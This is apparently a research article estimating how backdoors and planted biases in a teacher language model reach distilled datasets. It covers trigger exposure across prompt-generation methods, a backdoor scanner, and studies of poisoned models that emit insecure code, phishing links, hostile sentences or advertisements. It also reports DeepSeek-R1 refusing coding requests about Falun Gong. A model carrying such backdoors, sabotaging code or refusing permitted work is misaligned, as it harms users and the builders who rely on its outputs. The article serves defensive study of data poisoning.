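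Without any description, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, gives a similar rate of 16% for a Western open model from the same research. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%. With 250 answers per description, that is 68 vulnerable answers, about 20 more than at the 19% rate. If the answers are independent, chance would produce a gap this large about twice in 120 comparisons. But CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant increases for several politically sensitive subjects, including the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

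The refusals are harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app or online service, so the refusals came from the model, not an external filter. A smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers showed largely the same biases, often more strongly. The smaller model may have learned the behavior from those answers, but CrowdStrike didn't trace it to any training examples.

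The effect on code security remains uncertain. A researcher posting on LessWrong as gersonkroiz reports that their team could not reproduce it, though CrowdStrike had left out many details of the experiment. The effect also did not seem limited to subjects that are sensitive in China. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, which covers earlier CrowdStrike figures, gives a rate of flawed code of over 42% for projects described as belonging to the Islamic State, compared with about 23% for standard requests.

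No one has shown that DeepSeek intended the insecure code. CrowdStrike writes that it can't determine the cause and considers deliberate training for insecure code unlikely. It suggests that training the model to follow political rules may have created negative associations with certain groups as a side effect. Deliberate training is a more plausible explanation for the refusals, because Chinese law restricts what AI services may produce, but the test doesn't prove that either. Haselhorst and colleagues found unusual internal activity in Qwen2.5 on politically sensitive Chinese topics, but they also say their method can't establish intent.

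The topic would have little effect on the total amount of insecure code in a dataset. If 1,000 of a million coding prompts included the Tibet description, those 1,000 would produce about 272 vulnerable answers, 82 more than at the normal rate. The other 999,000 prompts would produce about 190,000.

### Why harmful test questions give a different rate

When the payload is compliance with harmful requests, researchers often test for it only with such requests, so a builder has to convert their false trigger rate before applying it to a whole dataset. If a share h of the prompts without the trigger are harmful requests, the rate for the pool is:

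f = h·f_harmful + (1 − h)·f_harmless

A model can't comply with a harmful request when it receives a harmless one, so for this payload the second term is zero. Suppose 0.1% of the prompts are harmful requests and the teacher complies with 12.7% of them without the trigger, as one of De Muri and colleagues' models did. The rate for the whole pool is 0.0127%, or 127 rows in a million. Applying 12.7% to every prompt would overstate this as 127,000 rows.

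For other payloads, the error can go in the opposite direction. A teacher that inserts product recommendations may rarely do so in a test with harmful questions, because a short refusal leaves little room for them. It might do so much more often in answers about cooking.

The attack success rate has the same limitation. If the hidden behavior is complying with harmful requests, a recipe request that contains the trigger still gets a recipe, so only prompts with both the trigger and a harmful request should count towards q.

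### Likely rates for each trigger

The table combines measurements (M) with judgments (J). The measured values for rare strings and dates come from Bullwinkel and colleagues, those for combinations of words from Sivapiromrat and colleagues, and those for tone from Haselhorst and colleagues. The values for topics come from Liang and colleagues' tests of planted opinions, facts and recommendations. The infection rate in those tests is an approximate upper limit on f.

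| Trigger | Likely q | a | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | Close to 0 (J) | 81–100% (M) | 0–7% on about 57 prompts (M) |
| Several words together | About 0.01% or less if unrelated (J) | 87% in classification (M) | Low overall (J); 41–43% with one of the two words, about 20% with an unrelated name (M) |
| Topic or name | 0.00–0.24% in general datasets (M) | 0–100% (M) | Up to about 1.1% (M) |
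| Date or claimed situation | Close to 0, or up to 100% if software adds it (J) | 88–92% on coding prompts (M) | 10–15% on coding prompts, 86% for one model (M) |
| Unusual tone | Below 0.1% (J) | 100% after near-miss training (M) | Rounds to 0% after near-miss training (M) |
| Common format | Several percent or more (J) | High (J) | Low if the format is distinctive (J) |
| Condition over several turns | 0 in single-turn data, higher in long conversations (J) | High with enough training (J) | Low unless one part is enough (J) |

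## What seed tasks, evolved instructions and topic lists put into the prompts

The exposure rate q depends largely on how a builder collects the prompts. If a company's name triggers the backdoor, that name might appear in a few hundred prompts in one pool, in none in a second and in every prompt in a third. In the cases below, people or a trustworthy model write the prompts, and the suspect teacher only answers them.

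### Expanding a set of seed tasks

Wang and colleagues wrote the 175 seed tasks for Self-Instruct with their labmates, and some of the tasks reflect university life. One is to write the syllabus of a course on language processing for PhD students, and another is to rank four American universities. A third is to predict how a news story about a Tesla crash will affect the company's share price. Wang and colleagues note that a model is more likely to write coding tasks if its examples include some, and the same presumably applies to tasks about Tesla.

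A seed's influence depends on how often it appears among the examples. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) reused the 175 seeds for its own dataset. Its generation script (tatsu-lab) picks three seeds at random for each request. The request text, copied in *alpaca inst gen*, specifies 20 tasks in total, so the model writes up to 17 new ones. Each seed therefore appears in about 1.7% of requests. If all requests contributed equally, about 890 of Alpaca's 52,000 tasks came from requests that included the Tesla story. If a tenth of those mentioned Tesla, q would be about 0.17% for this trigger, which is within the range Liang and colleagues found for topics.

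Subjects can also spread during generation. In Self-Instruct, two of the eight examples in each request are tasks the model wrote earlier, so a subject that comes up once can lead to more prompts like it. Alpaca's script prevents this by using only the original seeds as examples. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) replaces some of the seeds during the run, based on logs from the student's training, so a count of subjects in the first few thousand prompts may not hold for the rest.

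Builders have continued to use the same 175 tasks. *REFINE-AF* (2025) started from them and used Llama 2 and Mistral models to write new instructions. *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a Japanese dataset whose builders translated the seeds and had two native speakers correct them. Translation removes a trigger that is an English phrase, but a trigger that is a company remains as a subject, although its name may now be in Japanese script.

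De Muri and colleagues searched Alpaca's instructions for the trigger tokens of the older backdoors they had tested. The tokens were either absent or rare, appearing in around 1% of instructions.

### What similarity filters remove

Self-Instruct and Alpaca both compare each new instruction with all earlier ones using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. If two instructions have m and n words, and the longest sequence of words they share in the same order has length L, the score in Alpaca's script is:

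ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

The script drops a new instruction if its similarity score with any earlier one is above 0.7. "Write a short biography of Marie Curie" (seven words) and "What did Marie Curie discover?" (five words) share two words and score 0.33, so the script keeps both. This kind of filter removes repeated wording but does little to reduce repeated topics.

The filter also does little about repeated strings. A hundred differently worded prompts can all contain the same odd string, because one shared word barely raises the similarity score. The filter removes a prompt only when the rest of its wording is also similar to another prompt's. If someone adds a strange string to a copy of a ten-word instruction, the two versions score 0.95, and the script keeps whichever came first.

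Builders who want to limit repeated topics have to sort the prompts by subject. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a team that took prompts from WildChat and Alpaca, labeled each with its topics and tasks, and used the labels to select a varied set. This kind of sampling affects topics and strings differently. Suppose a pool of one million prompts includes:

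- 100,000 about cooking
- 500 about a certain politician
- 500 with a certain odd string, which is equally common in every topic

A builder now selects 50 prompts from each of 1,000 topics, including cooking and the politician. Cooking falls from 10% of the pool to 0.1%. Prompts about the politician fall from 500 to 50, but their share doubles from 0.05% to 0.1% because the new pool has only 50,000 prompts. The odd string has no topic of its own, so its share stays at about 0.05%, or 25 prompts. Sampling for variety therefore lowers the share of common topics, raises the share of rare ones and leaves the share of rare strings about the same.

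Alpaca's script has other filters that affect q by accident. It drops instructions that begin with punctuation, which would remove any that start with the deployment trigger from Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, since that trigger begins with a vertical bar. An instruction with the same trigger in the middle would pass. The script also drops instructions with words such as "music", "video" and "map", so few instructions in Alpaca would activate a backdoor that responds to questions about music.

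These checks apply only to the instruction. Many tasks also have an input, such as an article to summarize or a list to sort, which the script never compares or searches. In the Self-Instruct data, 56% of the worked examples have an input. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 write most kinds of inputs after showing it a fixed set of examples, including a paragraph about James Bond. Sivapiromrat and colleagues later used the same name as a trigger. A name can thus influence thousands of requests without appearing in a seed instruction, although the finished pool may not mention Bond often.

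More recent methods still use similar filters. *SeRL* (2025) keeps the 0.7 threshold and a list of banned words, and adds a check on difficulty. It samples several answers to each prompt and drops the prompt if the answers agree too often or too rarely. If a backdoored teacher supplied those answers and always gave triggered prompts the same refusal, this check could remove those prompts even if nobody was looking for a backdoor.

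### Rewriting prompts to make them harder

Seed tasks tend to produce short, simple prompts. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, in which a model rewrites prompts to make them harder. The WizardLM team started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and had ChatGPT rewrite them in four rounds, which produced a pool of 250,000. In each round, they chose one of six operations at random for every prompt:

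- add another constraint or requirement
- make the question deeper or broader
- replace general concepts with specific ones
- ask explicitly for several steps of reasoning
- add data or code, such as XML, an SQL table or JSON
- write a new prompt in the same field on a rarer subject

The third operation is the most likely to add names, places and dates, while the fifth adds formats and odd strings. The sixth moves the pool towards rare topics, so it should raise q for triggers on those topics and lower it for triggers on common ones.

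Suppose the pool includes the question "How do I make tomato soup?" In the first round, the model makes it more specific: "How do I make the roasted tomato soup that my grandmother in Naples served at Christmas in 1985?" In the second round, it adds two requirements: "Avoid canned soup from Campbell's, and put the steps in a table." Each round adds about 12 words, within WizardLM's limit of 10 to 20.

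| Added phrase | Trigger it could satisfy |
|---|---|
| "my grandmother in Naples" | A claim about the user's family, or Italy as a topic |
| "at Christmas in 1985" | A date, if the teacher responds to any year |
| "Campbell's" | A company name |
| "put the steps in a table" | A request for a table, but not a table in the prompt itself |
| Any two of these phrases | A combination of words, such as "Naples" and "table" |

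The original question could satisfy hardly any trigger except one about cooking or tomatoes. Backdoors that need a meaningless string, an unusual tone or more than one turn would stay inactive on the rewritten question too, because it has none of these. If the second round had added data instead, the prompt might have included a JSON list of pantry items. That would satisfy a format trigger, and its field names might resemble a rare string.

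Longer prompts also make combinations of words more common. Instructions in the Self-Instruct data average about 16 words. If four rounds each add 15 words, a prompt grows to 76, almost five times as long. If words are spread at random, a word that occurs in 1% of the short prompts would occur in about 4.7% of the long ones. Two unrelated words that are each this common would appear together in about 2,200 of a million long prompts, compared with 100 of a million short ones. The rate across the whole pool would be lower, because the pool also includes the original prompts and those from earlier rounds.

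Under WizardLM's rewriting instructions, the model must not omit tables or code already in a prompt, so data and code build up from one round to the next. If the original and brand-new prompts all start without data or code and every rewrite succeeds, about 40% of the prompts in the fourth round and about 24% of the whole pool would have added data or code. If a teacher's trigger is a common data format, it could appear in tens of thousands of these prompts.

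Other versions of the method would give different rates. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) omits the operation that adds data or code, so its prompts should contain far fewer formats. *Evolutionary Contrastive Distillation for Language Model Alignment* (2024) suggests constraints such as limited resources, a fixed order of steps or a narrower topic, the last of which is the most likely to add a name. In the method from *Incentivizing Reasoning*, some added requirements concern style, such as answering in the tone of Confucius. This puts a philosopher's name in the prompt but doesn't change the prompt's own tone, so it wouldn't satisfy a trigger that depends on how the user writes.

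*Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which the model generates its own ways to make each prompt more complex. A builder can't predict from this description what the rewritten prompts will contain, so they would have to count the names, dates and formats in the finished pool.

Evol-Instruct also includes a check that can remove the payload. WizardLM treats a rewritten instruction as failed if the answer to it contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words. If the suspect teacher supplied the answers, this rule would catch many short refusals, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. It would miss slanted opinions and insecure code.

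### Topic lists and personas

A list of topics lets the builder directly control some exposure rates. With 1,000 topics and 50 prompts on each, every topic makes up at least 0.1% of the pool. A topic that isn't on the list may hardly appear. But many triggers are narrower than the listed topics. If a company comes up in 5 of the 50 prompts about software and nowhere else, q is 0.01%.

Builders can also start from personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. A persona might include a job, a home town, an age and a few interests, so it can add several possible triggers to a prompt at once. *One Battle After Another* (2025) describes a test of how well models follow instructions over several turns. The test's creators drew 500 personas at random from a list that Meyer and Corneil published the same year.

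Suppose a builder did the same for training data and wrote 100 prompts for each persona. The triggered prompts would then arrive in groups, as with near-duplicates. If one persona in 1,000 works for the federal government, the sample has about a 39% chance of including at least one. The pool would therefore probably have no prompts from a federal employee, but if it had any, it would have at least 100, or 0.2% of the pool.

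It also matters whether the builder keeps the persona's description in the prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues' redistribution backdoor, for example, depends partly on a claim to work for the federal government. The teacher receives that claim if the description of a federal employee stays in the prompt. If the builder uses the persona only to come up with a question, the claim is left out, and the prompt may just be a question about policy.

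### Conversations with real users

Logs of real conversations contain much that nobody would put in a seed task. People paste in emails, contracts and error messages, including any names, dates and strange strings. Some users are angry or obsessed with a subject. Logs also include long conversations, but a builder who keeps only the first message of each one rules out triggers that span several turns.

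Logs often make up only part of a pool. WildChat, for example, supplied about 14% of the Olmo 3 mix. If a name occurred in 1% of the WildChat prompts and nowhere else, the mix would contain the name in about 3,000 prompts, and q would be 0.14%. Some of the 3,000 might be near-copies, because people copy popular prompts from each other.

Privacy measures can also change q. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million conversations with 25 models, replaces many personal names with placeholders such as "NAME_1". If a backdoor's trigger is a politician's name, it would appear less often in this version than in the original conversations. The replacement also puts an unusual string, the placeholder, into many prompts.

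The choice of pool may matter less for very common words. De Muri and colleagues designed some triggers from words that were common in one dataset. They also found these words in their other datasets, which covered general instructions, real conversations, mathematics and code, and they attribute this to the datasets all being in English. The words rarely occurred together, however.

### Text that every prompt shares

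The teacher usually receives more than the user's question. Software may add a system prompt, which gives the model general instructions, and a chat template, which marks where each message begins and ends. If this added text contains the trigger, then q = 1, as it does for an always-on bias.

Templates for widely used open models differ in what they add:

- Meta's template for Llama 3.1 adds a knowledge cutoff and a current date. The date stays at 26 July 2024 unless the software supplies another.
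- OpenAI's template for its gpt-oss models adds the actual date of the request.
- Alibaba's template for Qwen2.5 adds a sentence that names Qwen and Alibaba Cloud if the builder provides no system prompt. The Qwen3 template has no such default.

These details can decide whether a backdoor is active. De Muri and colleagues tested one backdoor whose trigger phrase gives the current year as 2024. Llama 3.1's fallback date is worded differently, but Li and colleagues' tests suggest that part of a date phrase can be enough to trigger a backdoor. A teacher that responds to any mention of 2024 might therefore show the payload on every suitable prompt, even if the builder runs it in 2026. This would be less likely if the attacker had trained the teacher with the same template, because the date would also have appeared in the normal examples and the teacher would have had to learn to ignore it.

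With gpt-oss, whether the payload appears could depend on the year in which the prompts are answered. If a dataset builder runs half the prompts in December and half in January, the payload might appear in only one half. For example, if the trigger is the new year and 200,000 of a million prompts ask for code, split evenly between the two months, a teacher that writes insecure code 90% of the time when triggered would do so in about 90,000 answers, all from January.

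Added text can also supply part of a trigger. The Alan Turing Institute's *Generating the prompts for experiments* shows the standard wrapper for Alpaca prompts, which opens with "Below is an instruction that describes a task". If a trigger needs both the word "task" and another word that occurs in 1% of prompts, a builder who sends every prompt in this wrapper raises q to 1%, because the other word is then enough to complete the trigger.

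Only text that reaches the teacher affects q. The WizardLM team sent ChatGPT the instruction alone and added a heading for the response only when they trained the student. Wang and colleagues also varied the labels and line breaks around each task during training. Text added during training can't activate the teacher's backdoor, because the teacher has already written the answers.

The template that adds text to each prompt comes as a file with the model, so an attacker who uploads an altered teacher can alter the template too. Without knowing the trigger, a builder can check whether the added text sets off the hidden behavior by sending the teacher the same few hundred prompts with and without that text and comparing the answers. A builder who uses a company's online service may not be able to see or remove all the added text.

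### Exposure by type of pool

In the table, percentages marked C are counts from real datasets, and everything else is a judgment. De Muri and colleagues counted the trigger tokens of several older backdoors in Alpaca, so their figure is probably too high for a trigger that is a meaningless string. The topic counts come from Liang and colleagues and cover HH-RLHF, where paid workers held the conversations, and what appears to be Tulu-3.

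| Prompt pool | Rare string | Words together | Topic or name | Date or claimed situation | Format | Unusual tone | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed tasks | 0 to about 1% (C) | Low | Low, higher for subjects in the seeds | Low | Moderate | Very low | None |
| Evolved instructions | Low, higher with added data | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | High with added data | Low | None |
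| Topic list | Very low | Low | Depends on the list | Low | Low | Very low | None |
| Persona list | Very low | Low | Moderate | High if the persona stays in the prompt | Low | Low | None |
| Conversations with people | Moderate | Moderate | 0.23% (C) | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Mixed public dataset | Low | Low | 0.09–0.24% (C) | Low | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Text added to every prompt | 0 or 100% | 0 or 100%, or raised by a partial match | 0 or 100% | 0 or 100% | 0 or 100% | 0 or 100% | None in single-turn data |

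## When the backdoored model writes the prompts itself

Some builders have one model write both the prompts and the answers. If that model has a backdoor, it may write the trigger into the prompts itself. The exposure rate q then depends on the teacher, so poisoning the teacher more heavily could raise q.

### How Magpie gets prompts from a model

Self-Instruct needs seed tasks and a written request for new ones. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MAGPIE*, did without both. Their method relies on the markers in the model's chat template and works in three steps:

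1. The builder sends the model only the marker that comes before a user's message. In the model's chat training, a message always followed this marker, so the model writes one, such as a question about how to build a nest.
2. The builder puts this message into the full template and sends it back. The model answers as if a user had typed it.
3. The builder repeats the process, getting different messages through random sampling, and then filters the results.

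The team collected three million rows from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and one million from the 70-billion version. The smaller model generated its three million prompts in about an hour and a half on four GPUs, while the answers took 50 hours. A builder can also add the marker again after an answer to get a second user message, so triggers that span several turns could appear.

The prompts a model writes can be very close to its training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes a test on OLMo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two models with public training data. The researchers prompted the models with template markers and searched the training data for the closest match to each output. They found that many outputs were exact or near copies of training examples. A backdoored model might reproduce poisoned examples in the same way.

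A row is affected only if the model writes the trigger in the first step and responds to it in the second. Some builders use a different model for the second step. Xu and colleagues, for example, had Qwen2 answer prompts that Llama 3 wrote. If only the first model has the backdoor, a prompt containing the trigger gets a normal answer.

### Recovering planted examples from a poisoned model

Bullwinkel and colleagues used almost the same first step to detect backdoors. Their scanner sends a suspect model the template text that precedes a user's message and collects 510 outputs, each with different sampling settings or a different random seed. They tested it on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The payload was the hostile sentence in 41 of the models and insecure code in the other six.

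The outputs often contained complete poisoned examples, each with the trigger, the rest of the prompt and the payload. The table gives average rates for the 45 models that the team itself had poisoned.

| Model | Payload | Outputs with the trigger | Outputs with the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Hostile sentence | 95.3% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Hostile sentence | 80.3% | 46.6% |
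| Gemma 3 (270 million) | Hostile sentence | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Hostile sentence | 67.5% | 0.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | Hostile sentence | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Insecure code | 50.8% | No fixed text to count |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 41.8% | No fixed text to count |

These rates are high partly because half of the poisoned models' training examples contained the trigger. A model that wrote user messages matching this data would include the trigger in about 50% of them. An attacker who poisons 2% of the examples, as Liang and colleagues did, should expect a much lower rate.

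The Llama 3.1 models backdoored with the hostile sentence wrote the trigger in two thirds of outputs but almost never followed it with the payload, possibly because they stopped at the end of the user's message. Stopping there would not protect a Magpie dataset, because the builder sends the message back to the model for an answer, and these models responded to the trigger every time in the team's ordinary tests.

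The scanner looks for the trigger by grouping similar outputs and keeping pieces of text that recur in at least a third of a group. It takes the pieces from the largest group, cuts them into candidate triggers and tests how each one affects the model. A candidate is suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and if it makes the answer more predictable and the model's normal answer unlikely.

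The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the hostile sentence and five of the six with insecure code, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In two of the five misses for the hostile sentence, the trigger was not among the selected pieces of text. In the other three, the scanner selected part of the payload instead. The team tested only fixed triggers and notes that methods for extracting memorized text are still unreliable.

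### Differences between the scanner and Magpie

The scanner's rates don't directly predict how often triggers would appear in a Magpie dataset, because the two procedures use different templates and sampling settings and select different outputs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues matched the template to the text their models had seen during poisoning. For Llama 3.1 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the template included a default system prompt. Xu and colleagues recommend omitting the system prompt unless a builder wants prompts on a particular subject or in a particular language. A model might write the trigger less often if the template differs from the one the attacker used, but neither team tested this.

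Sampling temperature controls how much a model favors its most likely tokens. The model divides each token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. Xu and colleagues used temperatures from 1.0 to 1.25 for the prompts and always took the most likely token for the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues used temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5, along with searches for the most likely text, and reported only averages over all settings.

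A higher temperature makes it harder for a model to repeat a memorized string exactly. Suppose a trigger has five tokens, and at each one the model gives the correct token a probability of 90% and a single alternative 10%. At a temperature of 1.0, it completes the trigger about 59% of the time. At 1.25, the probability of each correct token falls to about 85%, and that of the complete trigger to about 45%. But a higher temperature can also make the model start a rare trigger more often, so the complete trigger could appear more or less often overall.

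After sampling, the scanner searches for repeated text, while Magpie's filters remove repeated prompts. The training set for the hostile sentence had about 2,600 examples, and about half contained the trigger. If a model only repeated those examples' prompts word for word, removing exact duplicates from a million sampled prompts would leave at most about 1,300 with the trigger. New or slightly altered prompts with the trigger would pass this filter.

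Xu and colleagues also describe filters that score the answers and can remove refusals and repetitive text. These would probably catch the hostile sentence, since the model repeats it many times, but insecure code could easily get through. Most of their filtered datasets then keep only the longest answers, which favors payloads that appear in long responses.

### One related prompt in 512

Haselhorst and colleagues got a very different result from their Harry Potter model, which responds to an obsession with the series by quoting Voldemort. They sampled 512 outputs from it without a user prompt, at temperature 1.0 and with a limit of 30 tokens each. Claude Opus 4.7 then checked which outputs were about Harry Potter or expressed an obsession with any fictional series.

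Only one output was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*. It was too calm to activate the backdoor. An unaltered model might also have written it, since Harry Potter is a common subject, but the test did not include one for comparison.

For a dataset of one million self-written prompts, the two counts allow a wide range of rates at the usual 95% level:

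- One related prompt in 512 suggests about 1,950 in a million, but anything from about 50 to about 10,800 is plausible.
- Zero prompts that activate the backdoor in 512 still allows up to about 5,800 in a million.

If the model responded to every trigger, as it did in the team's main test, 5,800 such prompts would produce 5,800 affected rows before cleaning. That is more than twice the number in Liang and colleagues' query collections, where roughly 2,400 prompts in a million contained a trigger for the most common planted subject. The test therefore can't show that self-written prompts are safer than ordinary ones.

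A larger test would take little compute. At the speed Xu and colleagues report for their smaller model, generating the 300,000 prompts needed to rule out a rate of ten in a million would take about nine minutes on four GPUs.

Haselhorst and colleagues also scored the 512 outputs by how much the model's internal activity differed from that of a clean reference model. A meaningless number ranked first, the question about the book second, and an arithmetic statement third. Such a score could help a builder choose which self-written prompts to read first, although here it turned up only a prompt close to the trigger.

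### What should raise or lower the rate

The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify why one model wrote triggers so much more often than the other. None of the teams ran the full Magpie procedure on a backdoored model and counted the affected rows, so the effects below are mostly predictions.

More repetition of the trigger during training should raise the rate. Half of the training examples for Bullwinkel and colleagues' models contained the same string. Each of Haselhorst and colleagues' models was trained on only about 150 to 500 triggered examples, out of 3,000 to 10,000, and an obsession with Harry Potter can be worded in many ways.

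The share of poisoned examples in the training data does not by itself reliably predict how often a model will write prompts that activate its backdoor. If the Harry Potter model had written prompts in the same proportions as its backdoor training data, about 26 of the 512 would have activated the backdoor and about 26 more would have been near misses. It wrote no activating prompts and at most one near miss. One possible reason is that the original Qwen2.5 had already learned from a much larger set of conversations. If so, further training on clean examples after the poisoning might also make such prompts rarer, but neither team tested this.

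The model should also be more likely to write the trigger if the attacker's training included the user messages in the loss, because every poisoned example then directly trains it to do so. Many developers mask the user messages, which means they calculate the loss only on the answers. A model trained this way learns to respond to the trigger but gets no direct training in writing it.

Masking may not prevent the problem, however. Xu and colleagues report that Magpie still produces good prompts from models trained with masked user messages, and they suggest that such models memorize the general distribution of prompts indirectly. Their finding doesn't show that a model would also reproduce a rare trigger. To test this, researchers could train two backdoored models that differ only in masking and count the triggers in the prompts each one writes.

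Longer triggers should be harder to write. The probability of a complete trigger at a given place in the prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it:

P(trigger) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If a model has not memorized a long, meaningless string, it has practically no chance of writing it, because the token probabilities multiply to almost zero. If it has, the first token may be the only unlikely one, because the others almost always follow. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, the Llama 3.1 and Phi-4-mini models wrote the five-token deployment trigger more often than the eight-token date. This fits the prediction that models write shorter triggers more often, but the two experiments also used different payloads and training data, so length may not be the cause.

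They also tested triggers only at the start of the prompt, immediately after the template text. A model can write a trigger there before it has chosen a subject, whereas a trigger at the end of a long question depends on everything before it. Counts of exact copies would also be too low for backdoors that respond to part of a trigger, because a model could activate its own backdoor with an incomplete copy.

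### An earlier result with images

Researchers had already found a related problem in image classifiers. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when builders can't get the teacher's original training images and have to use substitutes. They planted ten backdoors in teachers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and trained students to match the teachers' probabilities.

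When the students learned from 10,000 clean, real photographs, the backdoors did not transfer. With three methods that used substitute images, three to eight of the ten backdoors transferred with a success rate above 90%.

Two of these methods create images by searching for inputs on which teacher and student disagree. The search maximizes the average difference between their probabilities:

max over P of E[D(T(x) ‖ S(x))]

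Here P is the source of the images, x is an image, T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and D is the same measure of difference that logit distillation minimizes. The student has no backdoor at first, so an image with the trigger would make it disagree strongly with the teacher. The search can therefore find something close to the trigger without anyone supplying it. Hong and colleagues found that some generated images resembled triggered images on a score designed to detect them.

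The third method also passed on backdoors, although it used patches of a single unrelated image that the teacher had no part in creating. Teacher-made inputs therefore can't be the only cause, and the team suggests that the teacher's probabilities carried part of the hidden behavior. Magpie doesn't search for disagreement, and its datasets contain only written prompts and answers, so the success rates from the image experiments can't be used to estimate how often Magpie would pass on a backdoor.

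## Biases that appear on ordinary prompts

An always-on bias can enter a dataset through any prompt, whether the builder used seed tasks, evolved instructions or real conversations. Before cleaning, the infection rate is the rate at which the teacher shows the bias on the prompts used. This rate can depend on the prompt pool, because in practice a teacher may show a planted bias in most of its answers to some kinds of prompts and in few of its answers to others.

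### Six biases planted with a few dozen examples

*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) measured how planted biases pass from teacher to student. In the paper's scenario, a company buys fine-tuning examples from a vendor, and an attacker pays some of the vendor's contractors to add poisoned ones. The attacker does not control the rest of the training or the student's prompts.

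In the main experiment, the team fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 teacher on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks, then trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 student on the teacher's answers to 5,000 prompts from ten other tasks. The payload was an advertisement for an invented company called Gibble. In one example, the task is to find two numbers in a list that add up to 53. The teacher gives the correct pair and then advertises a Gibble spreadsheet.

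The targeted version of the attack used 25 poisoned examples (0.25% of the teacher's training data), all from one task, summarizing product reviews. The untargeted version used 50 poisoned examples (0.5%) from various tasks. In both versions, the attacker drew prompts from the same tasks that later supplied the student's prompts.

The team planted five other biases, this time with a Qwen2 student. The table shows how often each bias appeared on the kind of task the attacker had poisoned.

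| Bias | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements in review summaries | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Phishing links in review summaries | 82.8% | 92.2% |
| Children's poems set in the United States, whatever the title | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Meat dishes suggested in summaries of food reviews | 46.8% | 72.4% |
| Password code with predictable random numbers | 75.8% | 88.5% |
| Code that imports an unverified library | 58.0% | 77.0% |

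Clean models showed these biases in at most 0.3% of answers. The student's lead over the teacher for advertisements is small compared with the variation among three runs (±9.8 points for the teacher and ±7.2 for the student). But students scored higher than their teachers in all 14 such comparisons in the main results, across payloads, model pairs and both versions of the attack.

In most tests the models always chose the most likely token, which can turn a modest preference for the payload into a consistent one and may explain part of this lead. In one test, the student led by 10.2 points with this method, but by only 4.6 and 8.0 points with two methods that randomly sample tokens.

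### A bias limited to one task

The targeted version works much like a backdoor with a topic as its trigger. The topic here is summarizing product reviews, a task the researchers had included in the student's prompts. It made up 10% of the pool (q), compared with at most 0.24% for the topics Liang and colleagues counted in public datasets. At the teacher's rate of 69.4%, about 347 of the 5,000 rows would contain the advertisement, an infection rate of 6.9%.

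The result depends heavily on the prompt pool. If 1,000 of a million prompts asked for summaries of product reviews, the same teacher would add the advertisement to about 694 rows, or 0.07% of the total. If no prompts asked for such summaries, the advertisement would appear in the data only through false triggers.

Chaudhari and colleagues found that neither the teacher nor the student showed the advertisement on other tasks, even closely related ones such as summarizing film reviews or classifying product reviews. However, each test used only 500 prompts, and finding no cases in 500 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, the pool of a million prompts could produce up to 6,000 affected rows from other tasks, compared with 694 from review summaries.

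### A bias that spreads to new tasks

In the untargeted version, the student showed the bias much more often than the teacher on tasks that neither had trained on. The next table separates these unseen tasks from the tasks in the student's training data. Its last row covers phishing links, and the others cover advertisements.

| Teacher and student | Teacher, student's tasks | Student, same tasks | Teacher, unseen tasks | Student, unseen tasks | Increase on unseen tasks |
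|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B | 69.2% | 73.6% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 6.0 times |
| Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B | 70.8% | 79.4% | 4.4% | 44.8% | 10.2 times |
| Qwen2 14B, Qwen2 7B | 63.2% | 74.2% | 1.6% | 38.0% | 23.8 times |
| Qwen2 14B, Gemma 2 2B | 63.2% | 69.4% | 1.6% | 46.8% | 29.2 times |
| Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B (links) | 63.6% | 69.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% | 5.7 times |

The paper's headline result is that students produced the advertisement 6.0 to 29.2 times as often as their teachers on unseen tasks. The highest ratio is mainly due to the teacher's low rate of 1.6%. If that test also used 500 prompts, 1.6% is eight answers, and a few more or fewer would change the ratio considerably. The students' rates vary much less than the ratios, from 32.0% to 46.8%.

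The teacher's rates matter most to a dataset builder. The first teacher advertised in 69.2% of its answers on tasks the attacker had sampled but in only 5.6% of its answers on others. A builder whose prompts differ from those the attacker expected would get far fewer affected rows. But 5.6% of a million rows is still 56,000, and the lowest rate in the table would give 16,000.

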